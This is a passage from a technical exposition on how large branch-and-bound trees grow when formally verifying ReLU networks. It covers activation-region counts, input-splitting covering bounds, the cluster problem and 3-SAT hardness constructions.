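The second limit counts only the combinations that occur. Let R be the number of activation regions in the input box, where an activation region is a set of inputs that has a nonempty interior and on which every neuron keeps the same state. Suppose the verifier immediately detects and closes every empty subproblem. It can also drop a subproblem that consists only of boundary points, where some neuron's input is zero, because neighbouring subproblems contain the same points.

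Every subproblem that the verifier splits then contains at least one activation region. Two subproblems at the same depth cannot share a region, because somewhere above them their paths took opposite sides of a split. At each depth, the verifier therefore splits at most R subproblems. Splits occur at depths 0 to u − 1, so there are at most uR splits in total. Each split adds one leaf to the tree, which starts with one, so the tree has at most

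uR + 1

leaves. Some of these leaves may be empty, which is why the limit is larger than R.

For a network with one hidden layer, R has a simple upper limit. Each neuron's input is an affine function of x, so its kink is a hyperplane: a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a flat surface of dimension d − 1 in general. Suppose m hyperplanes are already in place. A new one is itself cut by them into at most as many pieces as m hyperplanes can produce in d − 1 dimensions, and each piece divides one old region in two. Adding up these increases gives at most

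C(u, 0) + C(u, 1) + … + C(u, d)

regions, where C(u, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of u. For a fixed d and a large u, this sum grows like u^d/d!. If d is at least u, it equals 2^u.

With 50 unstable neurons and 5 inputs, the sum is 2,369,936. With 50 or more inputs, it is 2^50, or about 10^15, so the same neurons allow almost half a billion times as many regions.

If the verifier splits the neurons in the same order on every branch, the limit on the number of leaves is lower. After i splits, the number of subproblems that contain inputs is at most the number of regions that i hyperplanes can produce. Adding these numbers over all depths gives a limit of C(u, 0) + … + C(u, d + 1) leaves, which has one more term than the region count. For 38 kinks on a line, the limit is 1 + 38 + 703 = 742, the upper limit given earlier for network B with frozen bounds.

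| Inputs, with u = 50 | Regions R, at most | uR + 1 | Leaves with one fixed order, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2,551 | 1,276 |
| 2 | 1,276 | 63,801 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 118,496,801 | 18,260,636 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 6.7 × 10^11 | 5.1 × 10^10 |
| 25 | 6.3 × 10^14 | more than 2^50 | 7.5 × 10^14 |
| 50 or more | 2^50 | more than 2^50 | 2^50 |

The first limit is tighter once uR + 1 exceeds 2^u. With 25 inputs, even the fixed-order limit is two thirds of 2^50.

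The number of inputs therefore matters for ReLU splitting too, although the verifier never cuts an input interval. With one input, fixing a neuron as active restricts x to one side of a point, which determines the states of many other neurons. With two inputs, the constraint leaves half a plane, which many other kinks can still cross. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the kinks can all be independent, as in network C, and then every combination of active and inactive neurons contains some input.

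### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, a neuron's kink is usually a surface made up of several flat pieces. Within one activation region of the earlier layers, the neuron's input is affine in x, so the kink is flat there, but it can bend when it enters the next region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls these surfaces bent hyperplanes.

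We can count the regions layer by layer. The first layer, with n neurons, cuts the input space into at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) regions. Inside each region, the second layer acts like another n hyperplanes and can cut it into up to that many parts. Each further layer multiplies the bound by the same factor. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the result as O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) for ℓ layers, including an output layer without ReLUs. The exponent is the number of hidden layers, ℓ−1, times the input dimension, d.

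Suppose we arrange the 50 neurons in two hidden layers of 25, with 5 inputs. One layer can produce up to 68,406 regions, and two can produce at most 68,406², or about 4.7 billion. This is about 2,000 times the limit for a single layer of 50, but still a small fraction of 2^50.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a sharper formula that accounts for narrow layers. It sums products of binomial coefficients, C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · …, with one factor per layer. Each jₗ is at most d, and jₗ + jₖ ≤ nₖ for every earlier layer k. In the example with 25 neurons per layer and 5 inputs, the two indices add up to at most 10, so the second condition removes no terms and the result is again 4.7 billion. That condition changes the result only when an earlier layer has fewer than 2d neurons.

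Enumerating all the regions and solving a linear program on each therefore takes polynomial time if the number of inputs and the depth are fixed. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm is fundamentally faster in general.

### When the verifier misses empty subproblems

The limit uR + 1 holds only if the verifier detects empty subproblems. Otherwise it splits them like any others, and the number of open subproblems at one depth can exceed R. Each path still has at most u splits, but only if the verifier runs an exact check at the end.

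On Network B, a verifier that detects empty combinations of splits needs at most 742 leaves, while one that doesn't can need more than 134 million. Suppose a verifier keeps its root bounds, splits the subtracted neurons in order of their kinks' distance from zero, and ignores the split constraints when it computes a bound, as plain CROWN does. For this verifier, x = 0 belongs to every subproblem, even one with the contradictory constraints x ≥ 0.05 and x ≤ 0.03. The root bound at x = 0 is −0.15, and splitting a pair with kink t raises the bound there by at most (1 + |t|)/200. The first 26 splits raise it by less than 0.147 in total, so every combination of 26 splits is still open and the tree has at least 2^27 leaves.

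β-CROWN uses the split constraints, so it can close many of these subproblems. Zhou and colleagues also have an exact test for whether a single linear constraint contradicts the input box, but x ≥ 0.05 and x ≤ 0.03 each pass such a test on their own and conflict only together.

In deep networks, even a linear program can fail to detect that a subproblem is empty. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and a neuron in the next layer receives their difference minus 0.25. Its input is always −0.25, so it is never active. But if the verifier relaxes each ReLU to its own triangle, the difference can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, and the later neuron's computed input range is [−0.75, 0.25]. The verifier therefore treats this neuron as unstable. If it splits this neuron first, the linear program for the active case has a solution, even though no input to the network makes the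 neuron active.

A verifier can avoid this by splitting layer by layer. Once it has fixed all unstable neurons in the earlier layers, the input of the next neuron is affine in x, and a linear program determines exactly whether both states can occur. The proof of uR + 1 then applies without a more powerful solver. But the verifier can no longer split neurons near the output first, which is the order that reduced the tree for the maximum network from 2^(d−1) leaves to d.

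*DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that enumerates regions layer by layer. Starting at the first layer, the program checks which states each neuron can take under the constraints collected so far. If only one state is possible, it adds that constraint and moves on. If both are possible, it copies the subproblem and continues with one state in each copy. This produces a ReLU-splitting tree without empty branches, whose leaves are the feasible combinations of states. The program does not compute bounds on f during the enumeration, so it can't close a subproblem early, but the same list of regions can be used to check several properties of the network. On test networks for multiplication and obstacle detection, the method always reached the same verdict as the usual encoding of the whole network.

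### Polynomial growth for a fixed number of inputs

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, used the same geometry to prove that verification can take polynomial time in the number of neurons. For a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, d inputs and m outputs, their algorithm takes the hyperplane of every neuron, lists the regions between these hyperplanes, and solves linear programs on each one. The worst-case running time for each output constraint is of order

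m · d² · n^(d+2)/d!

times the cost of one linear program. If d is fixed, this is a polynomial in n, but its degree grows with d. Apart from the cost of each linear program, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 16 with two inputs and by 128 with five.

This result requires both a small number of regions and a way for the algorithm to find them. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the algorithm must identify which combinations of states can occur without trying all 2^n of them. They use a known method for moving through the regions of a hyperplane arrangement, which takes on the order of d · n^(d+1)/d! linear programs.

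Their second result is about two-level lattice networks, which compute N affine functions of the input, take the minimum within each of M groups of them, and output the largest of these minima. The output can change from one affine function to another only where two of the N functions are equal. These places form at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, and the order of all N functions is fixed inside each region between them. For a fixed number of inputs d, the running time again grows polynomially, with a factor of N^(2d+3).

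A lattice network can represent any continuous piecewise affine function, and therefore any ReLU network, but it may have to be much larger than the original network. Ferlez and Shoukry mention a family of deep networks whose number of distinct affine functions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The equivalent lattice networks would also grow exponentially, so a running time polynomial in their size would not make the original networks easier to verify, even in low dimension.

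These algorithms enumerate every region in the arrangement, whereas a branch-and-bound tree with good bounds may finish long before it has separated them all. Network B has 101 regions, so enumeration would need at least 101 linear programs to prove what branch and bound proves with one split. The polynomial results are worst-case guarantees, not estimates of the size of a typical tree.

### How many regions trained networks have

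The maximum region counts for deep networks come from carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average if its weights and biases are random. They proved that the expected number of activation regions in a sufficiently large cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(T · N)^d/d!

when the total number of neurons N is at least the input dimension d. The depth of the network does not appear in the exponent. The constant T depends on two assumptions: the gradients of the neurons' inputs must not be too large on average, and the biases must not be too concentrated around particular values. The theorem also requires that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. Hanin and Rolnick expected a similar result for those but had not checked the details.

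The one-input case shows why depth has so little effect. On a line, a new region begins wherever some neuron's input crosses zero. For one neuron to create many regions, its input has to cross zero many times. This requires either large swings, which need large gradients, or small swings and a bias that falls within their narrow range. Random weights rarely produce either.

Training could still change the number of regions, so Hanin and Rolnick counted them as several networks learned to classify handwritten digits. They counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The number started near N²/2, as for a single hidden layer, then fell slightly and recovered, but it never rose exponentially.

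They then tried tasks where having many regions should help. One network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons was trained to memorise random points in the plane with random labels. The estimate for 96 neurons and two inputs is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number of regions increased during 2,000 rounds of training, but only by a small constant factor. The layer-by-layer limit for this architecture is 529³, or about 148 million, far more than the trained networks reached.

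These measurements support the smaller estimate for networks with few inputs. They are weaker evidence about image classifiers, for which Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only along lines and planes. If an image has more pixels than the network has neurons, their theorem gives 2^N regions per unit of volume, which is no better than counting combinations. The theorem also gives only an average, and a trained network may not satisfy its assumptions, because T can grow during training.

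*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reviews several later experiments that support this. In one, the number of regions dropped rather suddenly late in training, at the same time as the network became more robust to adversarial inputs. In networks trained by reinforcement learning, the density of regions along the paths the system followed decreased during training. Another experiment found that the regions around the training data tend to be relatively simple.

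For tree size, it matters which kind of region these studies count. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six different definitions in the literature. Some depend on the states of the neurons and others only on the function the network computes, and counts of the first kind are never smaller than counts of the second. Network C computes a constant, so it has one linear region, but it has 2^20 activation regions and its smallest tree has 524,288 leaves. The R in uR + 1 must therefore count activation regions.

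Computing R in advance to predict the tree's size is impractical. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for one hidden layer. #P problems involve counting solutions, and experts do not expect polynomial-time algorithms for the hard ones. With two or more hidden layers, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the count within an exponential factor.

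### Fewer parts with joint relaxations

The number of activation regions also appears in a theorem about relaxations. Mao and colleagues compare how many parts a verifier must divide the input set into when it bounds each ReLU separately and when it bounds several together. The parts are convex polytopes, which can have faces at any angle, and the verifier must obtain exact upper and lower bounds on the output. The paper defines a method's partition complexity as the largest number of parts it needs to obtain these bounds on a given network and input set.

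Their condition for an exact result applies to the strongest relaxation that treats one whole layer at a time. If the polytopes together produce all possible outputs, and each polytope's image is still a convex polytope after every layer, then the relaxation adds no impossible points at any layer and its bounds are exact on each part. The maximum network meets this condition without any partition, so a joint relaxation needs only one part.

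For a general ReLU network, the theorem places the number A of activation patterns between the two types of relaxation:

parts with a joint relaxation ≤ A ≤ parts with a single-neuron relaxation.

The left inequality holds because A parts, one per activation pattern, are always enough. The network is affine on each such part, so the image after every layer is convex and every relaxation in the comparison is exact. A joint relaxation can need fewer parts, as the maximum network shows.

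The right-hand inequality needs a stronger assumption, that the verifier keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. It can fail for a verifier that stops as soon as its bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues argue that the verifier must separate all the patterns, because the triangle relaxation guarantees exact bounds only when no unstable neuron remains. But the relaxation can be exact without that guarantee. The function ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] has two patterns, and the triangle gives its exact range, [0, 1], with no split. For the maximum network, splitting from last to first gives exact bounds with d parts, although there are 2^(d−1) patterns.

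Requiring exact bounds also makes the theorem stricter than verification, which needs only a positive lower bound. In the two-input example from the previous section, two parts were enough to prove the output positive, but the lower bound of 2/3 was below the true minimum of 1, so an exact bound would need more parts.

Joint relaxations also require more computation per subproblem. To find the best partition, a verifier would have to determine whether the image of each part is convex and, if not, how to divide it. Mao and colleagues give a general procedure for this but leave an efficient version to future work.

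## How large an input-splitting tree can get

Input splitting has no limit like ReLU splitting's u splits per path, because a verifier can always split a box again. The size of the tree depends on how small the boxes must be before the relaxation gap falls below the margin δ.

### Covering the input box

Let the radius r of a box be half the length of its longest side, and let the original box be a cube of radius r₀. Suppose that the relaxation gap on every box of radius r is at most C·r, for some constant C. The true minimum of f on any box is at least δ, so the computed lower bound is at least δ − C·r, which is positive whenever r < δ/C. If the verifier cuts each side of the original cube into n equal parts, with n just above C·r₀/δ, all n^d small boxes close. About

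(C·r₀/δ)^d

leaves are therefore enough, however many neurons the network has. Bisection only produces powers of two, so its boxes may be up to twice as fine in each direction as they need to be.

| Inputs d | Boxes if C·r₀/δ is just under 2 | Boxes if C·r₀/δ is just under 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
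| 784 | about 10^236 | about 10^944 |

If C·r₀/δ is below 1, the root closes and the tree has one leaf, even for a 28 × 28 pixel image with 784 inputs. Just above 1, the upper bound rises to 2^d leaves, where d is the number of inputs. Each further halving of the margin δ multiplies the bound by 2^d, which is 32 for five inputs.

These numbers are upper limits, and a search can finish much sooner because it stops cutting a box once the box closes. But 2^d is also a lower limit if every path has to cut every coordinate at least once. With 784 inputs, bisection is therefore feasible only if boxes close before the verifier has cut most of their coordinates.

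### What the constant C contains

For a network with one hidden layer, we can write down a valid C. Let vⱼₖ be the weight from input k to neuron j, and wⱼ the neuron's weight in the last layer. On a box of radius r, the neuron's range has a width of at most 2r·Σₖ|vⱼₖ|. A triangle over a range of width W has a gap of at most W/4, which it reaches when zero is in the middle. Adding up the neurons with negative output weights gives

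C = ½ · Σⱼ |wⱼ| · Σₖ |vⱼₖ|.

The number of neurons matters only through its effect on this sum. Network A has 2 neurons and C = 1, while network B has 200 neurons and C = ½, because its output weights are only 1/100.

Depth can make C much larger. Under interval arithmetic, a neuron's range is at most s times as wide as the widest range in the layer before it, where s is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. The ReLU never widens a range. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so C can be as large as twice the product of the largest s in each layer. In a layer of neurons with 100 incoming weights of ±0.1, s is 10. If the signs are random, typical changes in the input mostly cancel and leave the layer at about their original size, but interval arithmetic bounds the worst case, so it widens the ranges tenfold. One more such layer multiplies C by 10 and the covering bound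 by 10^d, or 100,000 for five inputs.

A linear program with triangles over the same ranges is at least as tight as interval arithmetic, because each triangle lies inside the rectangle that interval arithmetic uses. The same C is therefore valid for the linear program, but usually far too pessimistic. When all neurons are stable on a box, the linear program is exact, while interval arithmetic still has a gap proportional to r because it doesn't track which terms cancel.

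On network A, this difference changes how fast the tree grows as the margin δ shrinks. When δ drops from 0.1 to 0.01, bisection goes from 30 leaves to 382 with the triangle relaxation, and from 1,039 to 130,943 with interval arithmetic. The triangle relaxation needs small boxes only along the kink, so a margin ten times smaller takes about ten times as many leaves. Interval arithmetic needs small boxes over the whole half of the square where the neurons are active, so it takes about a hundred times as many.

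### Anderson and colleagues on relaxation error

Anderson and colleagues proved a covering-type bound for networks with one layer of ReLUs. If the largest part of a partition has diameter D, the remaining gap is at most L·D for some constant L. In their proof, L can depend on the partition, so the gap is guaranteed to vanish under refinement only if one L works for all parts. The explicit C above is such a constant.

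They also show how their worst-case bound, the sum of the separate triangle gaps, changes with the input set. If shrinking the set scales both ends of every neuron's range by the same factor α, the bound also scales by α. This happens when a box shrinks towards a point where all the kinks meet. On most other small boxes, many neurons become stable and the sum falls faster.

The theorem assumes that the relaxed problem and the true problem have a common optimal input, but the bound holds without this assumption. At the input where the relaxation reaches its minimum, the relaxed output is below the true output by at most the sum of the triangle gaps, and the true output there cannot be below the true minimum. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption differently, by adding terms for the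 distance between the two optimal inputs, which is at most the diameter of the input set. The resulting bound is valid but looser than the original sum.

The rule for linear programs cuts along the kink with the largest term in the sum. This minimises the worst-case bound, not the actual error. Choosing a limited number of first-layer kinks to minimise the actual error is NP-hard. Finding a rule with the same guarantee for deep networks is an open problem.

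They also have a rule for cutting input coordinates, but it is for semidefinite relaxations. These replace the products of inputs and neuron outputs with the entries of a matrix, and they give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation but take more computation. The rule is to halve the coordinate whose interval reaches furthest from zero, i.e. the one with the largest max(|lₖ|, |uₖ|), where [lₖ, uₖ] is the interval for input k. They prove it for one hidden layer, after rescaling each neuron so that the absolute values of its incoming weights sum to 1. They also show that, of all ways to divide one coordinate into p intervals, equal widths minimise their bound on the relaxation's error, which supports cutting in the middle.

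This coordinate rule has limited use for estimating tree size. Given the intervals [9.9, 10] and [−1, 0.5], the rule cuts the first, although the second is 15 times as wide. One half keeps the old worst-case bound, and the bound on the other improves only slightly. For a symmetric interval such as [−1, 1], which the theorem excludes, both halves keep the old bound. The bound also does not tend to zero as a box shrinks around a point away from the origin, so it cannot replace C·r in the covering argument. The 2025 journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness*, presents the partitioning as a form of branch and bound.

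### Only boxes with low values stay open

A box of radius r can stay open only if it contains a point where f ≤ C·r, so the verifier needs small boxes only where f is small. The covering bound instead counts boxes as if f were close to δ throughout the input box.

Suppose f has a single minimum at x* and rises from it at a rate of at least s, so that f(x) ≥ δ + s·‖x − x*‖, where the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. This is a sharp minimum. An open box of radius r must contain a point within C·r/s of x*, so the whole box lies within (C/s + 2)·r of it. Boxes of side 2r that do not overlap can fit into this region at most

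(C/s + 2)^d

times. The number does not depend on r, so it limits the open boxes at every level in the same way. Here one level means halving every coordinate once. Boxes can stay open until r falls below δ/C, which takes about log₂(C·r₀/δ) levels. The size of the tree therefore grows with log(1/δ) instead of (1/δ)^d.

With five inputs and C/s = 2, at most 4^5 = 1,024 boxes are open at each level. If C·r₀/δ is 2^20 (about a million), the covering bound is 2^100, or about 10^30 leaves, but with a sharp minimum the tree has at most about 600,000. Halving the margin adds at most about 32,000 more. The number of open boxes per level can still grow exponentially in d. With 784 inputs and the same C/s, it could be 4^784, or about 10^472.

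The tree is larger when the minimum is flat. Suppose f equals δ on a surface of dimension k and rises at rate s away from it. The open boxes of radius r then have to cover a strip around this surface, so their number is proportional to (r₀/r)^k. This number is largest at the last level, where r is about δ/C, so the tree has about (C·r₀/δ)^k leaves, up to a factor that depends on d and C/s. If k = 0, the minimum is a point and the logarithm above replaces the power, while k = d gives the covering bound again.

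Network A is completely flat, with k = 2, and interval arithmetic needs about (1/δ)² leaves. The triangle relaxation needs only about 1/δ because an open box must also contain a kink. With linear relaxations, the number of leaves therefore depends on the dimension of the set where low values and kinks coincide.

### Convergence order and the cluster problem

Researchers in global optimisation have long studied this question, because branch and bound often cannot discard many tiny boxes around the minimum. They call this the cluster problem. Kearfott and Du analysed it for functions of one variable in *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*, and Du and Kearfott (1994) extended the analysis to several variables in *The cluster problem in multivariate global optimization*.

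The main concept is the convergence order of a bounding method. A method has order α if, on every small enough box of width ε, the range it computes for f exceeds the true range by at most K·ε^α, for some constant K. Halving the box's width halves this limit for order 1 and quarters it for order 2.

At a smooth minimum, f is nearly level, which makes nearby boxes difficult to discard. At a distance t from the minimum, f has risen by at least ½λt², where λ is the smallest curvature. A box n steps of width ε away can therefore survive only if K·ε^α ≥ ½λ(nε)², which means

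n ≤ √(2K/λ) · ε^((α−2)/2).

For order 1, this distance grows like 1/√ε, so the cluster can contain about ε^(−d/2) boxes, a number that grows without limit as the boxes shrink. For order 2, the distance is constant. For orders above 2, it falls below one step and the cluster disappears.

Du and Kearfott tested this on the function (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², using two versions of interval arithmetic. They started with a box-width tolerance of 0.1 and halved it four times. The first-order version left 119, 236, 467, 927 and 1,057 boxes, so the number roughly doubled at each of the first three halvings, as the formula predicts for two inputs. The second-order version left 13, 12, 14, 12 and 11. The formula does not apply if the curvature is zero in some direction. In that case, Du and Kearfott expected a method to need at least order 3 to avoid a cluster.

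The constants can matter as much as the order. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) reviews later work by Neumaier, who found that even second-order bounds can leave a number of boxes that is exponential in the dimension. Wechsung and colleagues then showed that the number of boxes depends on the constant in front of ε². A small constant can eliminate the cluster, while a large one makes the number exponential. The factor (C/s + 2)^d plays the same role for a sharp minimum.

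Optimisers stop when their bounds are within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. A verifier only has to show that the minimum is above zero, so the margin δ replaces the tolerance. Kannan and Barton's worst-case condition for closing a box around the minimum then becomes a width of at most (δ/τ)^(1/β), where β is the order of the bounds and τ is the constant. For β = 1, this is the covering condition r < δ/C in different notation. With second-order bounds, boxes could be as wide as √(δ/τ), which would halve the exponent of 1/δ in the covering bound.

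According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020), first-order methods generally take time polynomial in 1/ε to minimise a smooth function, where ε is now the tolerance, and second-order methods take a constant times log(1/ε). That constant can be very large if the function curves much less in one direction than in another at its minimum.

### Why a kink at the minimum helps

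ReLU networks are not smooth, and the bounds that verifiers use on them are generally only first-order. If the kink of a cancelling pair is in the middle of the box, halving the box only halves the pair's gap. For a smooth function, this would lead to a cluster. But Kannan and Barton cite a result by Wechsung that first-order bounds can be enough if the minimum is at a point where the function has no derivative.

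If a piecewise affine function has a unique minimum point in the box, that point is at a kink or on the boundary of the box. Anywhere else, the function is affine around the point, so it either decreases in some direction or is constant there and has other minimum points. A unique minimum is also always sharp, because the function has finitely many affine pieces. On each piece that touches x*, f rises at a positive rate in every available direction, and the smallest of these rates is positive. On the remaining pieces, f exceeds δ by at least a fixed amount. The tree of a ReLU network with a unique minimum therefore grows with log(1/δ) once δ is small enough.

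But the rate s can be tiny. For example, a network that approximates x² with straight segments of length h has a slope of only h next to the minimum, so C/s is C/h. On boxes much larger than the segments, the function looks smooth, and first-order bounds produce a growing cluster of open boxes, as in Du and Kearfott's experiment. The cluster stops growing only when all the open boxes lie on the two segments next to the minimum.

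Linear relaxations can also converge faster than first order on such a network. In network B, each halving of the interval cuts the gap to a quarter, the rate of a second-order method, until the intervals are about as short as the distance between kinks, 0.02. Below that length, an interval contains at most one kink, and its gap shrinks in proportion to its length.

If more than one point attains the minimum, these points form one or more flat pieces, and the estimate is (1/δ)^k, where k is the largest dimension of any piece. A network can easily produce flat pieces of this kind because an inactive neuron outputs zero over a whole region.

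### When the margin is zero

The covering bound becomes infinite at δ = 0. In that case f > 0 is false but f ≥ 0 is true, and a verifier may prove f ≥ 0 by closing every subproblem whose bound is at least zero.

Bisection can fail to terminate on such a property. In network A with δ = 0, the squares along the kink have a negative bound however small they are, so the search never ends. ReLU splitting still needs only 2 leaves. Bisection can also fail when the kink is not diagonal. If both ReLUs take x − 0.3 as input, bisection never cuts exactly at the kink, so the interval containing it always remains unverified. A verifier that could cut at 0.3 would finish immediately.

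ReLU splitting is finite because the linear program at the end of each path is exact, even if the minimum is zero. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (Puranik and Sahinidis, 2017) describes a similar distinction for branch and bound in general. Under suitable conditions, the search reaches any positive tolerance after finitely many steps, but it finds the exact optimum in finite time only in special cases.

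Bisection can finish at zero margin if the bound becomes exact on small boxes around the minimum, a property Dym calls eventual exactness. For example, the function |x − 0.3| = ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(0.3 − x) has a minimum of zero, and the triangle relaxation finds it without splitting because the lower edges of the two triangles add up to |x − 0.3|. Bisection therefore fails at zero margin only if the bound stays inexact near some minimum point, however small the boxes.

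A zero minimum can also prevent the verifier from refuting the strict property f > 0. For f(x) = |x − 0.3|, the only violation is at x = 0.3. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and tests only the midpoints of its intervals never tests this point. It also can't prove the property on any interval containing the point, so it keeps splitting. A linear program would return x = 0.3 as the minimizer of its bound, and evaluating f there would refute the property.

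A very small positive margin has almost the same effect as zero. With δ = 10^−6, bisection needs 3,145,726 leaves for network A.

### Inputs that need few cuts

The exponent d in the covering bound assumes that the verifier cuts every input equally finely. This is wasteful if some inputs hardly affect the gap. For one hidden layer, we can split C into a separate constant for each input,

cₖ = ½ · Σⱼ |wⱼ| · |vⱼₖ|,

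again adding up only neurons with negative output weights. On a box whose half-width in coordinate k is rₖ, the gap is at most Σₖ cₖ·rₖ. Halving coordinate k halves its term and leaves the others unchanged. If the terms of some inputs add up to much less than δ, the verifier never has to cut those inputs. The number of inputs it does have to cut is the effective dimension.

A network with 784 inputs and a margin of 1 might have five inputs with terms of 1 each and 779 with terms of 0.0001 each, for a sum of 5.0779 at the root. If the verifier cuts two of the five intervals into quarters and the other three into eighths, the sum falls to 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.0779, or about 0.95, and every box closes. This takes 4² · 8³ = 8,192 leaves. Longest-edge bisection does not use these terms. On a cube, it cuts each of the 784 inputs once before cutting any twice, so it could produce 2^784 boxes in the first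 round alone.

The effective dimension stays high if the influence is spread evenly. If all 784 terms are 0.01, their sum is 7.84, and the verifier has to cut nearly every coordinate three times to bring it below 1, which produces more than 10^700 boxes. Each input has little influence, but leaving most of them uncut would leave too large a gap.

An input with no influence also makes the minimum flat along its axis, which increases k in the estimate (1/δ)^k. This enlarges the tree only if the verifier cuts that input. Both halves then have the same gap as before, so the verifier has to do the remaining work twice. Anderson and colleagues likewise warn that a badly chosen partition may not improve the bound.

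Effective dimension in this sense is the number of important coordinates, not directions. In the version of network A with d inputs, the neurons depend only on the sum of the inputs, which is a single direction, but a verifier that cuts only along the axes has to cut every coordinate. Having few important directions therefore helps bisection only if those directions are close to the coordinate axes.

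The ranking of the inputs can also change during the search. Only unstable neurons contribute to the gap, and different neurons are unstable on different boxes. An input that affects the gap at the root may have no effect on it in a smaller box, where all the neurons that depend on that input are stable. Practical verifiers therefore usually re-estimate the benefit of each cut for every box.

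## Networks that encode logic and graph problems

The last two sections give upper limits, which do not show that any network needs a large tree. To show that, researchers build ReLU networks whose worst-case output answers a hard question from logic or graph theory. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would also answer those questions quickly.

### One clause as four ReLUs

The logic problem used is usually 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. A formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause has three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation, and is true if at least one of them is true. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true.

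Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns such a formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and a literal has the value xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. A clause with literal values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ adds

⅔ · [ReLU(ℓ₁ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₂ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₃ − ½)] − ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − ⅓)

to the output g.

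| Literal values | First three ReLUs, weighted | Fourth ReLU | Contribution to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

The fourth ReLU subtracts the surplus when more than one literal is true, so every true clause contributes exactly 1/3. Inputs between 0 and 1 gain nothing, because rounding each input to the nearer end never lowers g. The maximum of g over the box is therefore

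(m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. Proving f = m/3 − g > 0 means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the margin is unsat/3.

At the root, the triangle relaxation gives no information about the formula, because its bound on f is 0 for every formula. Each literal's ReLU has the input range [−½, ½], and the top edge of its triangle is ℓ/2. The relaxation therefore allows every clause to count as true when all inputs are ½.

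To improve the bound, the verifier has to fix variables. Cutting xᵢ at ½ makes all the literal neurons of xᵢ stable. Splitting one of those neurons makes the same cut, and stabilises the others too once the bounds are recomputed. The linear program then has an optimum with xᵢ at exactly 0 or 1, so the cut in effect assigns the variable a truth value. ReLU splitting and bisection therefore both try assignments one variable at a time.

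One of Soltanalian's test formulas has three variables and all eight clauses they can form. Every assignment leaves exactly one clause false, so the maximum of g is 7/3. The first cut doesn't change the bound. After two cuts, the last variable would have to be both true and false, so the tree closes with 4 leaves.

A network made of 20 separate copies has 60 inputs and 640 ReLUs. Its relaxed maximum is 160/3 and its true maximum is 140/3. If the threshold is 50, halfway between them, the verifier has to lower its bound by more than 10/3. Each copy can lower the bound by only 1/3, and only after two cuts, so every path needs two cuts in each of at least 11 copies. With either method, that makes 22 cuts per path and a tree with 2^22 = 4,194,304 leaves.

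### Adding noise to the weights

Networks A, B and C contain exact duplicates of neurons, which trained networks are unlikely to have. Perhaps all hard networks depend on such coincidences, and a little noise in the weights would make them easy. Soltanalian tests this idea with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the network, random noise changes every weight and bias, and the running time is averaged over the noise. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the noisy values are clipped to [−2, 2] and rounded.

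A margin of 1/3 would be too small in a large network, because up to 14m + 4 parameters change at once. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum of g is 20m/60 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 18m/60 for the others, so a threshold of 19m/60 is at least m/60 from the maximum in both cases.

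The proof then bounds how much the noise can change the output. At any input, the output changes by at most a weighted sum of the parameter changes, whose weights add up to at most 23m. With σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005, the average of this sum is at most about 0.009m, while the distance to the threshold is about 0.017m. Both are proportional to m, and large deviations from the average become exponentially unlikely as m grows. The noise therefore leaves the answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), which is over 99.96% because the formulas in the proof have at least 64 clauses.

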